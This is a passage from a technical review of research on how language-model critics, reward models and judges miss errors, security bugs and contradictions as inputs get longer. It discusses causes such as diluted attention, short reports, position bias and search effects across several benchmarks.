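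*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that classifiers that screen text for unsafe content lost about 50 points of recall as texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words. Their accuracy on clean text hardly changed, so they raised few extra false alarms. Either a stricter threshold for flagging text or dilution could explain this pattern, because a classifier that picks up less evidence of a problem will also answer "safe" more often.

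The conventional search system in the test by Gollapudi and colleagues is the clearest case of a pure search problem. It gave the right document the same score in a collection of 10,000 documents as in a collection of 500, but the larger collection had more wrong documents that might happen to score higher. The system therefore failed more often, although it judged each document just as well. The formula above doesn't apply directly, because the system had to pick one document rather than report everything suspicious, but the cause is similar.

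### Short reports

The best evidence that models report fewer errors in longer texts comes from machine translation. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mark errors in translations from English into German and Spanish, and from Japanese into Chinese. The models had to quote each error, explain it, and give its category and severity.

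The models judged the same translations in units of three sizes: segments of one or a few sentences, whole documents, and random groups of five documents. These units averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, including the source text. The models reported fewer errors in the same material when the units were longer. Domhan and Zhu also used the reports to rank translation systems by quality. For Haiku and GPT-4o, the rankings agreed less with those of human experts as the units got longer.

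This design is much better than comparing naturally short and long texts, because the sentences and their errors were the same at every size. The five documents in a group were unrelated, so longer inputs did not make errors harder to recognize by moving the evidence further away. One weakness is that a segment on its own lacks context. A model might wrongly flag a pronoun that the previous paragraph would have explained, so some of the reports that disappeared in longer units may have been false alarms.

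At least some of the errors that models leave out in longer texts are real. When the models saw the whole document but judged one sentence at a time, they reported about as many errors in long units as in short ones, and their reports on long units matched the human annotations better than before. Diluted attention is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, because the full text was still competing for attention. Dilution also appears small at these lengths. With a score of 10, the attention formula gives a weight of over 99% at 103 tokens and 89% at 2,713.

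Models may also report fewer errors in longer texts because a complete list would be longer than almost any ordinary chatbot reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when it judged a whole document, but about 1,000 tokens in total when it judged the same document's segments separately. Repeated formatting in the separate answers accounts for little of this gap, since a document had only about five segments on average. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of the replies were shorter than 516 tokens.

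Domhan and Zhu tested whether longer examples in the prompt would get models to write longer error reports. They used five examples that roughly matched the length of the text to be judged, each with its list of errors. The models reported only marginally more errors, and their rankings still got much worse in longer units. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on such examples did work, which suggests that the tendency to write short reports comes from training and that a few examples in a prompt aren't enough to override it.

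But the search calculation could produce a similar decline. A document contained about five segments and a group of documents about 26. With d′ = 3 and α = 2%, recall would be 83% for a single segment, 64% for five and 43% for 26. Judging one sentence at a time would remove this decline too, because the critic would no longer have to limit false alarms across a whole document. The experiment is strong evidence against dilution at these lengths, but either a cautious critic or one that stops writing too soon could produce its results.

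Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that models report more errors in longer passages, even when the passages contain none. This can be consistent with Domhan and Zhu's results because the two groups made different comparisons. Suppose a model reports one error in each of five segments when it sees them separately, and three errors in total when it sees them together. The longer passage has more reported errors than any single segment, so its score is lower, but it has fewer than the five segments combined.

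These models date from 2024, and newer ones write much longer answers, so the gap may have narrowed. But *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) still had its judge mark translations sentence by sentence because earlier methods often missed errors in longer inputs.

### Less effort for each passage

A critic may also reason less about each passage when it has many to check. *Reasoning Shift* found that models reason less about a math problem when other material accompanies it. One of its conditions is closer to checking a document, because the model had to solve two unrelated problems in the same prompt. The paper reports that on olympiad-style problems, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning fell from about 23,100 tokens for a single problem to 13,700 for each of two, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%.

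When the extra material was a long irrelevant text, the models mostly cut back on checking their work. Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first answer and 36% fewer afterward, when it would otherwise have checked that answer. This is worrying for models used as critics, because their job is to check. But the evidence comes from math and science questions, and a prompt with two problems is very different from one with 100 passages.

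In code review, recall can fall sharply when a model makes fewer reports. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 sets of proposed software changes with 1,505 known issues. In one condition, the model got each changed piece of code with a short description. In another, it worked as an agent in Claude Code and could look through the rest of the project. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote almost two comments per piece of code in the first condition, but only about one for every 11 pieces as an agent. Its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%.

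Claude's results fit a stricter threshold, with far fewer reports but much better ones. GPT-5.2's results don't fit this explanation as well, because the agent version wrote about 22 times fewer comments and its recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%, but its precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. If it had noticed the same problems and reported only those it was surest of, its precision should have risen more. It seems more likely that it didn't examine most of the code closely. The comparison is observational and provides little evidence about the effect of length itself, since the agents differed in their tools and instructions as well as in how much they could read.

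### When 500 extra tokens lower the score

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, blames diluted attention for a similar problem in code review. The test used 350 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review before accepting. The human reviewers' comments served as the list of known issues. Eight models each reviewed 100 of the pull requests with three prompts. The shortest prompt had about 2,000 tokens and contained the changed code, a summary and some basic information. The second added related code from the project, bringing the total to 2,200 tokens, and the third added an outline of the tests, bringing it to 2,500.

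All eight models scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the shortest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.190 to 0.122 out of 1. Its score fell most on issues that reviewers could only understand by looking at the surrounding code, which the longer prompts were meant to supply.

An extra 500 tokens can hardly dilute attention enough to cause this drop. With a score of 10, the formula gives a weight of 92% at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 2,500. Kumar accepts that length alone can't explain the drop, and argues that models fail to focus on the changed lines when there is other code next to them. The other code would then be competing for attention, just as one high-scoring token can receive more attention than thousands of neutral ones. This may be right, but Kumar didn't measure attention, and there are more ordinary explanations.

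The instructions asked for four to six issues whatever the prompt contained, so a model with more code to look at may have used some of its comments on the added code, leaving fewer for the changes that the human reviewers had discussed. The prompts may also have differed in more than the additions. According to the specification, the extracts from the changed files take up 400 to 800 tokens, but the second prompt was only 200 tokens longer than the first. If both figures are right, something else in the second prompt was shorter, possibly the changed code itself.

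The scores combine recall with precision and several other qualities and subtract points for invented problems, so they don't show how many errors the models missed. Kumar gives the share of issues found, between 21% and 31%, only for the shortest prompt. Two Mistral models did slightly better with 2,500 tokens than with 2,200, which contradicts the claim that all eight models "degrade monotonically." The study suggests that more background can make a review worse, but it doesn't show that attention runs out at 2,500 tokens.

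### How to tell the causes apart

A controlled test could separate these explanations. Suppose experimenters plant errors in 10 of a document's 100 passages, and a reader can recognize each error from its passage alone. The experimenters first show the critic each passage by itself and ask whether it contains an error. They then ask the same question about each passage with the whole document in the input. If the critic now misses more errors, the longer input is the cause, whether through dilution or some other effect of length, because the critic still has only one passage to judge and a short answer to write.

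Next, the researchers ask the model to list all the errors in the document. If recall falls further, the likely cause is caution, a short report or less effort per passage. Varying the number of errors in documents of the same length would help distinguish these causes. A model that stops after a certain number of reports would find a smaller share of the errors when there are more of them, while one that is only cautious should find about the same share.

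The experimenters could also have the critic rate every passage from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error. If the flawed passages get clearly higher ratings than the clean ones but don't appear in the critic's list, the critic can recognize the errors but isn't reporting them. If the ratings are about the same, asking for a longer list will mostly produce more false alarms.

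## How the position of an error changes the chance of finding it

In most tests that move an error through a text, models find it more often in some places than in others. Diluted attention, caution and short reports need not cause this pattern, because they could all lower recall equally in every part of a text. The worst place is the end in some tests and the middle in others. Part of this difference comes from the task, since versions of the same model have done worst in different places in different tests.

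### Security bugs moved through a file

Sovrano and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using three types of security bug caused by mishandling user input: path traversal, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting lets an attacker insert code into a web page, where other visitors' browsers run it.

The researchers placed five real bugs of each type at different positions in files of four sizes. If the function with the faulty line had fewer than 500 characters, they moved the whole function. Otherwise, they rewrote the faulty line and a few lines around it as a new function of about 500 characters. They moved each bug 500 characters at a time, so a file of 4,000 characters has eight positions for the bug, and files of 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters have 16, 32 and 50. That makes 106 positions,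 or 530 files for the five bugs of each type.

Six models each checked every file five times, copying out the line they identified as faulty. They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and two of Mistral's Mixtral models. No file was longer than 25,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens, because Llama 3 couldn't take much more input.

All six models found fewer bugs as the bugs moved deeper into the file, a pattern that Sovrano and colleagues call "lost in the end". In the largest files, the three most accurate models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3) mostly found bugs near the beginning. Their scores didn't rise again for bugs near the end, so the pattern wasn't U-shaped. These models had trouble finding SQL injection bugs once files exceeded 4,000 characters (less than three pages).

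Combining the results from all four file sizes exaggerates the effect of position. Every position beyond 16,000 characters was in the largest files, while positions in the first 4,000 characters were spread evenly over all four sizes. The combined results therefore compare early bugs in files that average about 13,000 characters with late bugs in files of 25,000. Detection fell more steeply with position than with size, which leads Sovrano and colleagues to suggest that position matters more, but some of that steepness probably comes from size. The better evidence is that models missed more of the late bugs even within the 25,000-character files.

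The location of the models' wrong guesses also depended on file size. In files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters, wrong guesses were spread fairly evenly. In files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters, they clustered in the first 6,000 characters, although the real bugs were equally likely to be anywhere. This tendency may explain part of the models' success with early bugs, because a model that tends to name lines near the start will be right more often when the bug is there, even if it is no better at judging that part of the code.

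Position may have no effect in short pieces of code. *SoK* (2025) found no significant link between recall and the position of a vulnerability within a single function. A typical function in the files Sovrano and colleagues collected had about 1,000 characters, so even a bug at the end is close to the beginning.

### Errors planted in long answers

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) varied the position of errors in prose instead of code. They tested reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to write better ones. Some reward models are generative judges, which write their verdict as text, and others are sequence classifiers, which output only a score.

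The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 answer each of 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. From these answers they made pairs that were identical except for one insertion, which was a false statement or harmful content in one version and a similar statement that was true or harmless in the other. Without the matching insertion, a judge could have rejected the flawed answer merely because something interrupted the text. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit their surroundings, while the harmful content came from a list of set phrases.

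Huang and colleagues used one insertion for every 1,000 tokens of an answer. The published total of 7,200 pairs implies that each pair tested one position. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then give one pair, an answer of 2,000 tokens two, and so on up to eight, for a total of 36 per prompt. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 pairs. If an answer of 8,000 tokens had instead contained eight errors at once, nobody could tell which position the judge had reacted to.

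The team ran this test on one model of each kind. GPT-4o, the generative judge, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It was least accurate when the error was in the middle. The classifier, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, lost less accuracy as answers got longer, but it was more accurate when the error was near the end.

For GPT-4o, an error's position in the answer may have differed from its position in the input. In the benchmark's main results, generative judges read all the competing answers together and chose the best one. If GPT-4o also read both versions together in this test, an error at the end of the first version or the start of the second was about halfway through the input. The U shape would then describe positions within each answer and be hard to compare with tests in which the model reads a single text.

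Choosing between two nearly identical answers is easier than finding an error in one document, because a judge that sees both only has to notice where they differ and decide which version is right. GPT-4o was also a weak generative judge, scoring 60.9% on the main benchmark, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4. Stronger judges may lose less accuracy, or none, when the error is in the middle.

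Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models need long examples in training. They built 30,000 pairs of better and worse answers, sorted them into four groups by length, and trained classifiers and generative judges on each group. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they had trained on. The generative judges tended to do better after training on longer answers.

A lack of long training examples may therefore be one reason generative judges do worse on long texts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the four groups may have differed in subject or difficulty as well as length. The experiment also measured accuracy on the whole benchmark, so it does not show whether training on longer examples would help a judge notice errors in the middle of a text.

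### Other tests with code

In *Bug in the Code Stack*, Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024) tested much simpler errors and found that models generally did better when the error was at the top or bottom of the input, and many did worse when it was near the middle. They joined short Python samples into programs of 500 to 16,000 tokens and inserted one syntax error, such as a missing colon or a mismatched bracket, at one of five depths. The model had to give the line number and the type of error. The 11 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Length affected some models far more than others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% at 500 tokens to 74% at 16,000, while Claude 3 Opus's fell from 84% to 18%.

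Lee and colleagues ran each combination of length and depth only five times per model, so a dip in any one model could easily be due to chance. That makes 25 runs per model at each length, but GPT-4o's published score of 91% at 1,000 tokens isn't possible with 25 runs, so the actual number of runs may have been different.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) found that models were much more likely to find errors near the start of a program than near the end. They planted simple faults, such as a swapped operator or a loop that runs one step too far, in about 1,300 Python and Java programs. Ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received the code with a description of what it should do and had to name the faulty line. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and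 6% were in the last quarter.

Those percentages are shares of the faults that models located, not detection rates. If each quarter contained the same number of faults, models were about nine times as likely to locate one in the first quarter as in the last. Haroon and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest in the first quarter and lowest in the last for each type of fault, so models clearly did better on early faults than on late ones. However, some of the gap may come from miscounted lines, because the researchers checked the line number that the model gave. If the programs had no printed line numbers, a model could recognize a late fault but give the wrong number because it miscounted the lines above.

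In another test, Haroon and colleagues shuffled the functions in Java programs whose fault a model had already located. Shuffling didn't change what the programs did, but accuracy dropped by 83%. A drop that large suggests that the order of the code affected the models' answers, although some drop was inevitable because a model that locates a fault once won't always locate it again.

*Order Matters!* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that the order of the input affected accuracy. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat received a failing software test and a list of the functions it had run, and had to rank the ten most suspicious. When the faulty function came first in the list, it was ranked most suspicious for 57% of the Java bugs, compared with 20% when the researchers reversed the list so that it came last. The difference nearly disappeared when they split the list into groups of ten.

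If a model that cannot locate the bug ranks the functions in the order given, it will be right whenever the faulty function is first and wrong whenever it is last. The gap between 57% and 20% therefore reflects both how well the models recognize faults in different positions and their tendency to default to the given order.

There is little evidence for much longer inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *∞BENCH*, turned each of several hundred code libraries into a single file, averaging about 115,000 tokens, and put an obvious error in one function. Models did so badly at first that the researchers gave them four functions to choose from. GPT-4 then found the error 39.6% of the time, compared with 18.0% for Kimi-Chat, 2.3% for Claude 2 and 0.8% for YaRN-Mistral. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from random choice because answers that named none of the four functions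 counted as wrong. GPT-4 scored 39.6% when told to repeat the code of the four functions first, but only 15.7% when simply asked to think step by step.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared scores by position in three of their tasks and found no consistent trend. GPT-4 scored higher on early answers when it had to look up a value in a long list, but higher on late ones when it had to name a speaker in a film script. The researchers also cut out the middle of texts that were too long for a model. In the lookup task, this removed some of the answers, so Kimi-Chat's scores dropped steeply for answers in the middle. The same kind of cut could remove an error from the middle of a very large program, and the model would seem to have overlooked it.

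### Why the worst place differs

The table compares what models had to do in the tests that found a clear effect of position.

| Test | Length of text | Required answer | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovrano and colleagues | 1,000–6,000 tokens | One faulty line | Start | End |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1,000–8,000 tokens | The better of two answers | Start and end | Middle |
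| Huang and colleagues, classifier | 1,000–8,000 tokens | A score for each answer | End | Earlier parts |
| Lee and colleagues | 500–16,000 tokens | Line number and type of error | Top and bottom | Near the middle |
| Haroon and colleagues | About 250 lines on average | One faulty line | First quarter | Last quarter |
| Rafi and colleagues | A list of functions | A ranking of ten functions | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |

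The first two tests both used versions of GPT-4o on texts of similar length. The models did worst on security bugs at the end of a file and on errors in the middle of a prose answer. The worst position therefore probably depends on more than how a model is built.

One difference is that Sovrano and colleagues' models could report only one line. Suppose a model detects every real bug but also flags harmless code in 5% of the 500-character blocks, and it reports the first line it flags. It will find a bug in the first block every time, in the eighth block 70% of the time and in the fiftieth block 8% of the time. Its detection rate will fall toward the end of the file even though it is equally accurate on every block. Its wrong answers will also cluster near the start.

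This rule can't fully explain the results. In a file of 8,000 characters, it would produce nearly five times as many wrong guesses in the first half as in the second, but the actual guesses were spread fairly evenly. It may still contribute to the effect in larger files, where a model has more opportunities to stop too early. Asking models to list every suspicious line would show how much it contributes.

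The tests also differ in how much surrounding code the model has to consider. A missing colon is an error whatever the surrounding code, but a database query that includes a user's text is dangerous only if no other part of the program has made that text safe. The model may therefore have to check code far from the query. When Sovrano and colleagues moved a function, they may also have changed its distance from the code the model needed to check. Some bugs late in the input could therefore have been harder to find because of that distance rather than their position.

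### Results for newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on models released in 2026. This is a serious gap, because most of the models above are from 2023 and 2024 and had little or no room to reason before answering. The newest is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, but the figures of 56% and 6% combine its results with those of nine other models.

Results vary in other studies that include newer models. In financial documents, He and colleagues found that models did best on errors near the end and worst on those in the middle. *Not All Needles Are Found* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 retrieved facts almost perfectly at every depth. But GPT-5 mini fell to about 80% at the exact midpoint, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

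An instruction not to make things up created another weak area for GPT-5 mini, in the middle and later parts of long texts. The test was about facts, not errors, but it suggests that an instruction meant to prevent false answers can reduce a model's success more at some positions than at others. Warning a critic against false alarms might have a similar effect.

### How a model's design favors some positions

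Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a simplified model this favors tokens near the beginning, and that the advantage grows with the number of layers. An early token can influence the final token both directly and through the tokens in between that have drawn on it.

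*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) calculates how much each token influences the last one in a simple case where every token draws equally on itself and all earlier tokens, roughly as in a model before training. In a text of four tokens, each has a 25% share of the influence after one layer. After two layers, the first token's share is 52%, because the first layer's output for every token already included part of it.

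For a long text and a model with H layers, Chowdhury's formula for the influence of a token at relative position x is

influence = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

An influence of 1 would be an equal share. With three layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has an influence of 10.6, and a token at the halfway point has 0.24.

The causal mask alone would make tokens' influence decline steadily toward the end of the input. Real models also have residual connections, which carry a token's existing content forward and add each layer's result to it. The last row of the table shows the influence when a token keeps half its content at each layer and takes the other half from the average.

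| Share of influence on the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The shares in the last row form a small U. Chowdhury measured a similar shape in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and found that the broad shape remained after training. But in this calculation only the last token gets the increase at the end, and in practice that token is usually the end of the prompt. Token 3, next to it, has the smallest share. Residual connections alone therefore don't explain why errors throughout the last part of a document might be easier to find.

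Position encodings are a better explanation for that. They give the model the order of the tokens, and several common types also weaken attention between distant tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from the attention score for each token of distance. RoPE, another common type, rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position, which usually weakens attention over distance less than ALiBi's penalty does.

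The bias toward recent tokens opposes the causal mask's bias toward early ones. For a penalty of m per token and t layers, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is about t / (e^m − 1) tokens before the end. With a penalty of 0.01 and 24 layers, that distance is about 2,400 tokens, so the most influential token would be the first one in a 1,000-token text and about 70% of the way through an 8,000-token text. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out residual connections, but it shows how the most influential position could change with text length in the same model.

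*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the causal mask, residual connections and position encodings in one theory. It compares the theory's predictions with the measured influence of tokens in trained models, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average mismatch was about 85% smaller than for a theory based on attention alone, so these parts of the design probably shape how much influence each position has.

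The causal mask could help explain why models did better on early faults in the tests by Haroon et al. and Rafi et al. Position encodings could help explain why the Skywork classifier did better near the end. Together, the two could produce the dips in performance in the middle that Lee et al. and Huang et al. found.

But a passage containing an error can strongly influence a model's output without the model detecting the error, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the measured influence predicts retrieval accuracy. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) also states that its mathematics doesn't prove that causal masks and residual connections always produce a U-shaped curve. Some recent models probably have both features yet retrieve facts almost perfectly from any part of a text, so training can apparently overcome the effects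 of the design, at least for simple retrieval.

### What models learn about where errors occur

Models may also learn from their training data where to expect an answer. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere during training, accuracy was not U-shaped. When it was always first or last, networks with position encodings did well at both ends and worse in the middle. These networks had no residual connections and were far simpler than a language model, but the experiment shows that the position of answers in training can produce a U-shaped pattern.

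Sovrano and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained on many files with early bugs may have learned to report bugs near the beginning instead of examining the rest of the code. Bugs in the real files mostly came early, and the models' wrong guesses in 25,000-character files had nearly the same distribution.

This would explain the location of the wrong guesses more directly than the models' design does. It would also explain why GPT-4o had trouble with late security bugs but not with late errors in prose, where it may have learned different habits. But a model that stops at the first suspicious line would also make most of its wrong guesses early, so the similarity between the two distributions isn't proof. Sovrano and colleagues suggest training models on files with evenly spread bugs. If the wrong guesses then spread out too, that would be much stronger evidence.

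Huang and colleagues also attribute the Skywork classifier's preference for late errors to its training. Classifiers learn from pairs of answers to the same instruction. The instruction comes first, so the paired inputs differ only in their later part. This could lead a classifier to give less weight to the instruction, but it doesn't explain why the end of an answer should matter more than its beginning. Position encodings may be the more likely cause, because classifiers of this kind usually compute their score from the last token, which is closest to the end of the answer.

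Testing models on files without bugs would help distinguish a tendency to guess early lines from an inability to judge late code. If a model's false reports cluster near the start of these files, it has that tendency. Asking about one function at a time, while still providing the whole file, would then show whether the model also has trouble judging late code.

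## Contradictions between distant parts of a document

A reader can recognize April 31 as an error without checking the rest of the document, but finding a contradiction requires comparing two passages. The paper by He and colleagues accidentally contains two contradictions. Its introduction gives the average length of the test documents as 3,784.6 words, but a table four pages later gives 4,544.7. The same table reports an average of 4.2 errors per document, although the annotators' rules allow no more than four.

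A model can connect two contradictory passages when it reads the second one, or later while it writes out its reasoning. This may get harder as the passages get farther apart, as the contradiction involves more passages, or as the document gets longer, but few experiments vary only one of these factors.

### When someone else has found the pair

Much of the research on contradictions leaves out the task of finding the conflicting statements. *CLASH* (2026), which deals with conflicts between policy documents, points out that earlier methods for legal and regulatory text assume the relevant pair of statements is already known.

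Models detect contradictions fairly well when they are given the conflicting statements together. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a judge model had an F1 of 81% on one standard collection of sentence pairs and 95% on another. It also caught 84.3% of contradictions in short passages that included five consistent claims, compared with 85.3% when the contradiction was on its own.

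The judge's false alarms are more worrying for anyone checking a whole document. Its precision on the passages fell from 92% to 82% when they contained several claims. In the first collection of sentence pairs, it reported a conflict in 31% of the pairs in which one sentence neither supported nor contradicted the other. Most pairs of related sentences in a long document are of this kind, so a critic that compared them all at this error rate would report far more false contradictions than real ones. Dropping the less confident reports would not have helped on these pairs, because the judge gave every conflict it reported a confidence of at least 0.85.

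ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of documents, was an early test in which models had to find the contradiction themselves. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes each flawed document as having exactly one sentence that conflicts with another part, such as "Zully never donated her kidney" in a story where she did. In one setting, GPT-4o detected 79% of the flawed documents and wrongly flagged 30% of the others.

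### Inconsistencies planted by experts

FIND, which Lovering and colleagues built, is a much harder test. It has 375 test documents, each with a planted inconsistency that took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review. The median document has 35,000 tokens, or almost 90 pages, and a quarter have more than 78,000 tokens.

Eleven models listed the inconsistencies they found, and GPT-4.1 checked whether each list included the planted one. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%, o3 53% and Claude Sonnet 4 39%. The table shows the two best models' results by document type. For the precision figures, the experts graded GPT-5's reports on a sample of 25 documents of each type.

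| Type of document | Average length (tokens) | Gemini 2.5 Pro recall | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5 reports per document | GPT-5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and economic reports | 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 1.9 | 65% |
| Analyses of planned bond sales | 12,000 | 71% | 67% | 3.4 | 46% |
| Quarterly company reports | 63,000 | 61% | 73% | 2.8 | 42% |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 45% | 52% | 2.9 | 43% |
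| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40% | 43% | 4.3 | 66% |

Some of these inconsistencies fall within a single table or sentence. In one document, a table gives total school enrollment as 5,155, although its rows add up to 5,208. In another, a sentence counts revenue due in more than a year as a short-term liability, which a reader with some knowledge of accounting could immediately recognize as wrong. The experts' guidelines distinguished short-range from long-range inconsistencies, but Lovering and colleagues don't report separate scores for them, so the 64% is an average over errors that differ greatly in how much of the document a model has to connect.

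### What explains the decline with length

Recall on FIND was much lower for longer documents. Averaged over the published results for all 11 models, it was 61% for documents under 10,000 tokens, 39% for those between 10,000 and 20,000, and 16% for those over 100,000. Document type may account for part of this drop, because nearly all of the shortest documents were economic reports or bond analyses and nearly all of the longest were books or municipal disclosures. Even among documents under 10,000 tokens, the models found 72% of the inconsistencies in economic reports but only 43% of those in bond analyses.

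After adjusting for the source of the document and the type of inconsistency, Lovering and colleagues estimate that recall fell by 2.6 percentage points per 10,000 tokens for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 4.3 points for o3. At GPT-5's rate, lengthening a document from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would lower recall by about 23 points.

Cutting long documents short doesn't explain the decline. The researchers gave the models at most 105,000 tokens of any document, which removed the end of up to 83 of the 375. This could have produced a decline by itself, since no model can find an inconsistency in pages it never received. But the cut removed evidence only for the two Gemma models, and only in two documents, because the experts had mostly worked in the first half of each document. Because of the cap, FIND provides no evidence about inputs longer than 105,000 tokens.

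The effects of length and depth are hard to separate because the experts didn't vary position deliberately. On average, the evidence was 24% of the way through a municipal disclosure and 28% of the way through an employment report. Since the disclosures were much longer, their inconsistencies usually came after far more text. The conflicting passages may also have been further apart.

GPT-5 seems to have put less effort into each page of the longer documents. It wrote an average of about 9,100 tokens, including its reasoning, for each employment report and 10,000 for each municipal disclosure, even though the disclosures were many times longer. Lovering and colleagues argue that the limit of 20,000 output tokens can't explain the missed inconsistencies, because the models didn't reach it. That rules out the limit itself, but the models may still have learned to stop early.

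The number of reports also grew slowly. Graders judged about 2.6 of GPT-5's reports per municipal disclosure to be correct, and normally at most one of these was the planted inconsistency. If GPT-5 tends to list only a few findings, it can fill the list with natural errors and leave out the planted one. The prompt may have encouraged short lists, since its instructions were to find "meaningful inconsistencies that matter" and submit only the best results.

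GPT-5's precision was as high on municipal disclosures as on employment reports, but its recall was only half as high. This suggests that GPT-5 listed only a few inconsistencies, or only the clearest ones, rather than that it was generally unable to tell inconsistencies from consistent text. The high precision could also reflect more natural errors in the documents, which would give the model more chances to be right.

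Detection also varied with the type of inconsistency. GPT-5 found 68% of numeric inconsistencies, 70% of conceptual or logical ones and 54% of structural ones, such as a sentence that refers readers to the wrong table. Structural inconsistencies were more common in the longest documents, which accounts for part of the gap. After adjustment, the remaining difference for GPT-5 was about 10 points and could have been due to chance.

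### Inconsistencies that were already there

Models also find inconsistencies that nobody planted. GPT-5 correctly reported 136 new inconsistencies in 50 computational linguistics papers, or nearly three per paper. None of them changed a paper's conclusions. Two of the researchers graded GPT-5's reports and agreed on 68% of them before discussing their differences.

Half of the papers also had an inconsistency that the authors fixed in a later version. GPT-5 found it in 12 of these 25 papers. It can therefore report several real problems in a paper and still miss the one that the authors thought worth correcting. These papers averaged only about 20,000 tokens, so great length can't be the main reason for the misses.

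Lovering and colleagues also tried the models on a late draft of their own paper. They changed the best models' recall in the discussion section to about 55%, which contradicted the 64% and 61% in a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro found this contradiction and GPT-5 missed it. GPT-5 did notice a real mistake in the draft, which gave the size of the test set as 375 documents in one place and 420 in another.

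Another of Gemini's comments shows why apparent contradictions need careful checking. The abstract mentions 196 suggestions, but the averages in a table imply about 208. Both numbers are right because the abstract leaves out the 12 known inconsistencies that GPT-5 found. To work this out, Gemini would have needed the abstract, the table and the section that reports those 12 inconsistencies.

Natural errors in a set of 45 financial reports were by far the hardest to find. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, found five (11%), and GPT-5 found three. Length is again a poor explanation, because these reports averaged 48,000 tokens, less than the FIND average of 63,000. The number of evidence spans is a better one, since each natural error had 19 on average, mostly cells in long tables, compared with about five for the planted inconsistencies.

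As with the two halves of a contradiction, small failure rates compound when a model must get every span right. If it were 96% reliable per span and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right 82% of the time for five spans and 46% for 19. At 89% reliability per span, the figure for 19 spans would fall to 11%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a model might not try to add up the column at all. Still, errors in long sums could be hard to find even when all the numbers are on the same page.

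### Chinese financial documents

FinED-Bench, built by He and colleagues, has 973 mostly short documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. GPT-4o had the best overall F1, 48.34%. A model gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error, so it gets none for finding a wrong unit but calling it a formatting error.

Five of the types are reasoning errors, which include conflicting clauses, dates in an impossible order and values that differ between sections. GPT-4o's F1 was 38% on these errors, compared with 52% on errors of general knowledge. It found 57% of the reasoning errors, more than the 44% that two finance students found in a sample of 100 documents. But it was right about only 28% of the errors it reported, compared with 85% for the students.

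Values that differ between sections were especially difficult. GPT-4o found 60% of these errors, but fewer than one in ten of its reports of them were correct. Financial documents contain many figures that differ for good reason, such as sales in two years. Doubling a document's length also roughly quadruples the number of pairs of figures to confuse, so the search can grow much faster for contradictions than for errors in single passages.

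Reasoning before answering seems to help models reject false contradictions more than it helps them find real ones. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-14B's precision on reasoning errors rose from 16% to 41%, while its recall rose only from 17% to 23%.

He and colleagues created some of these errors by joining paragraphs from distant parts of a document, such as the first and the last, and having GPT-4o write a contradiction between them. These errors are well suited to testing the effect of distance, but He and colleagues don't report scores by distance.

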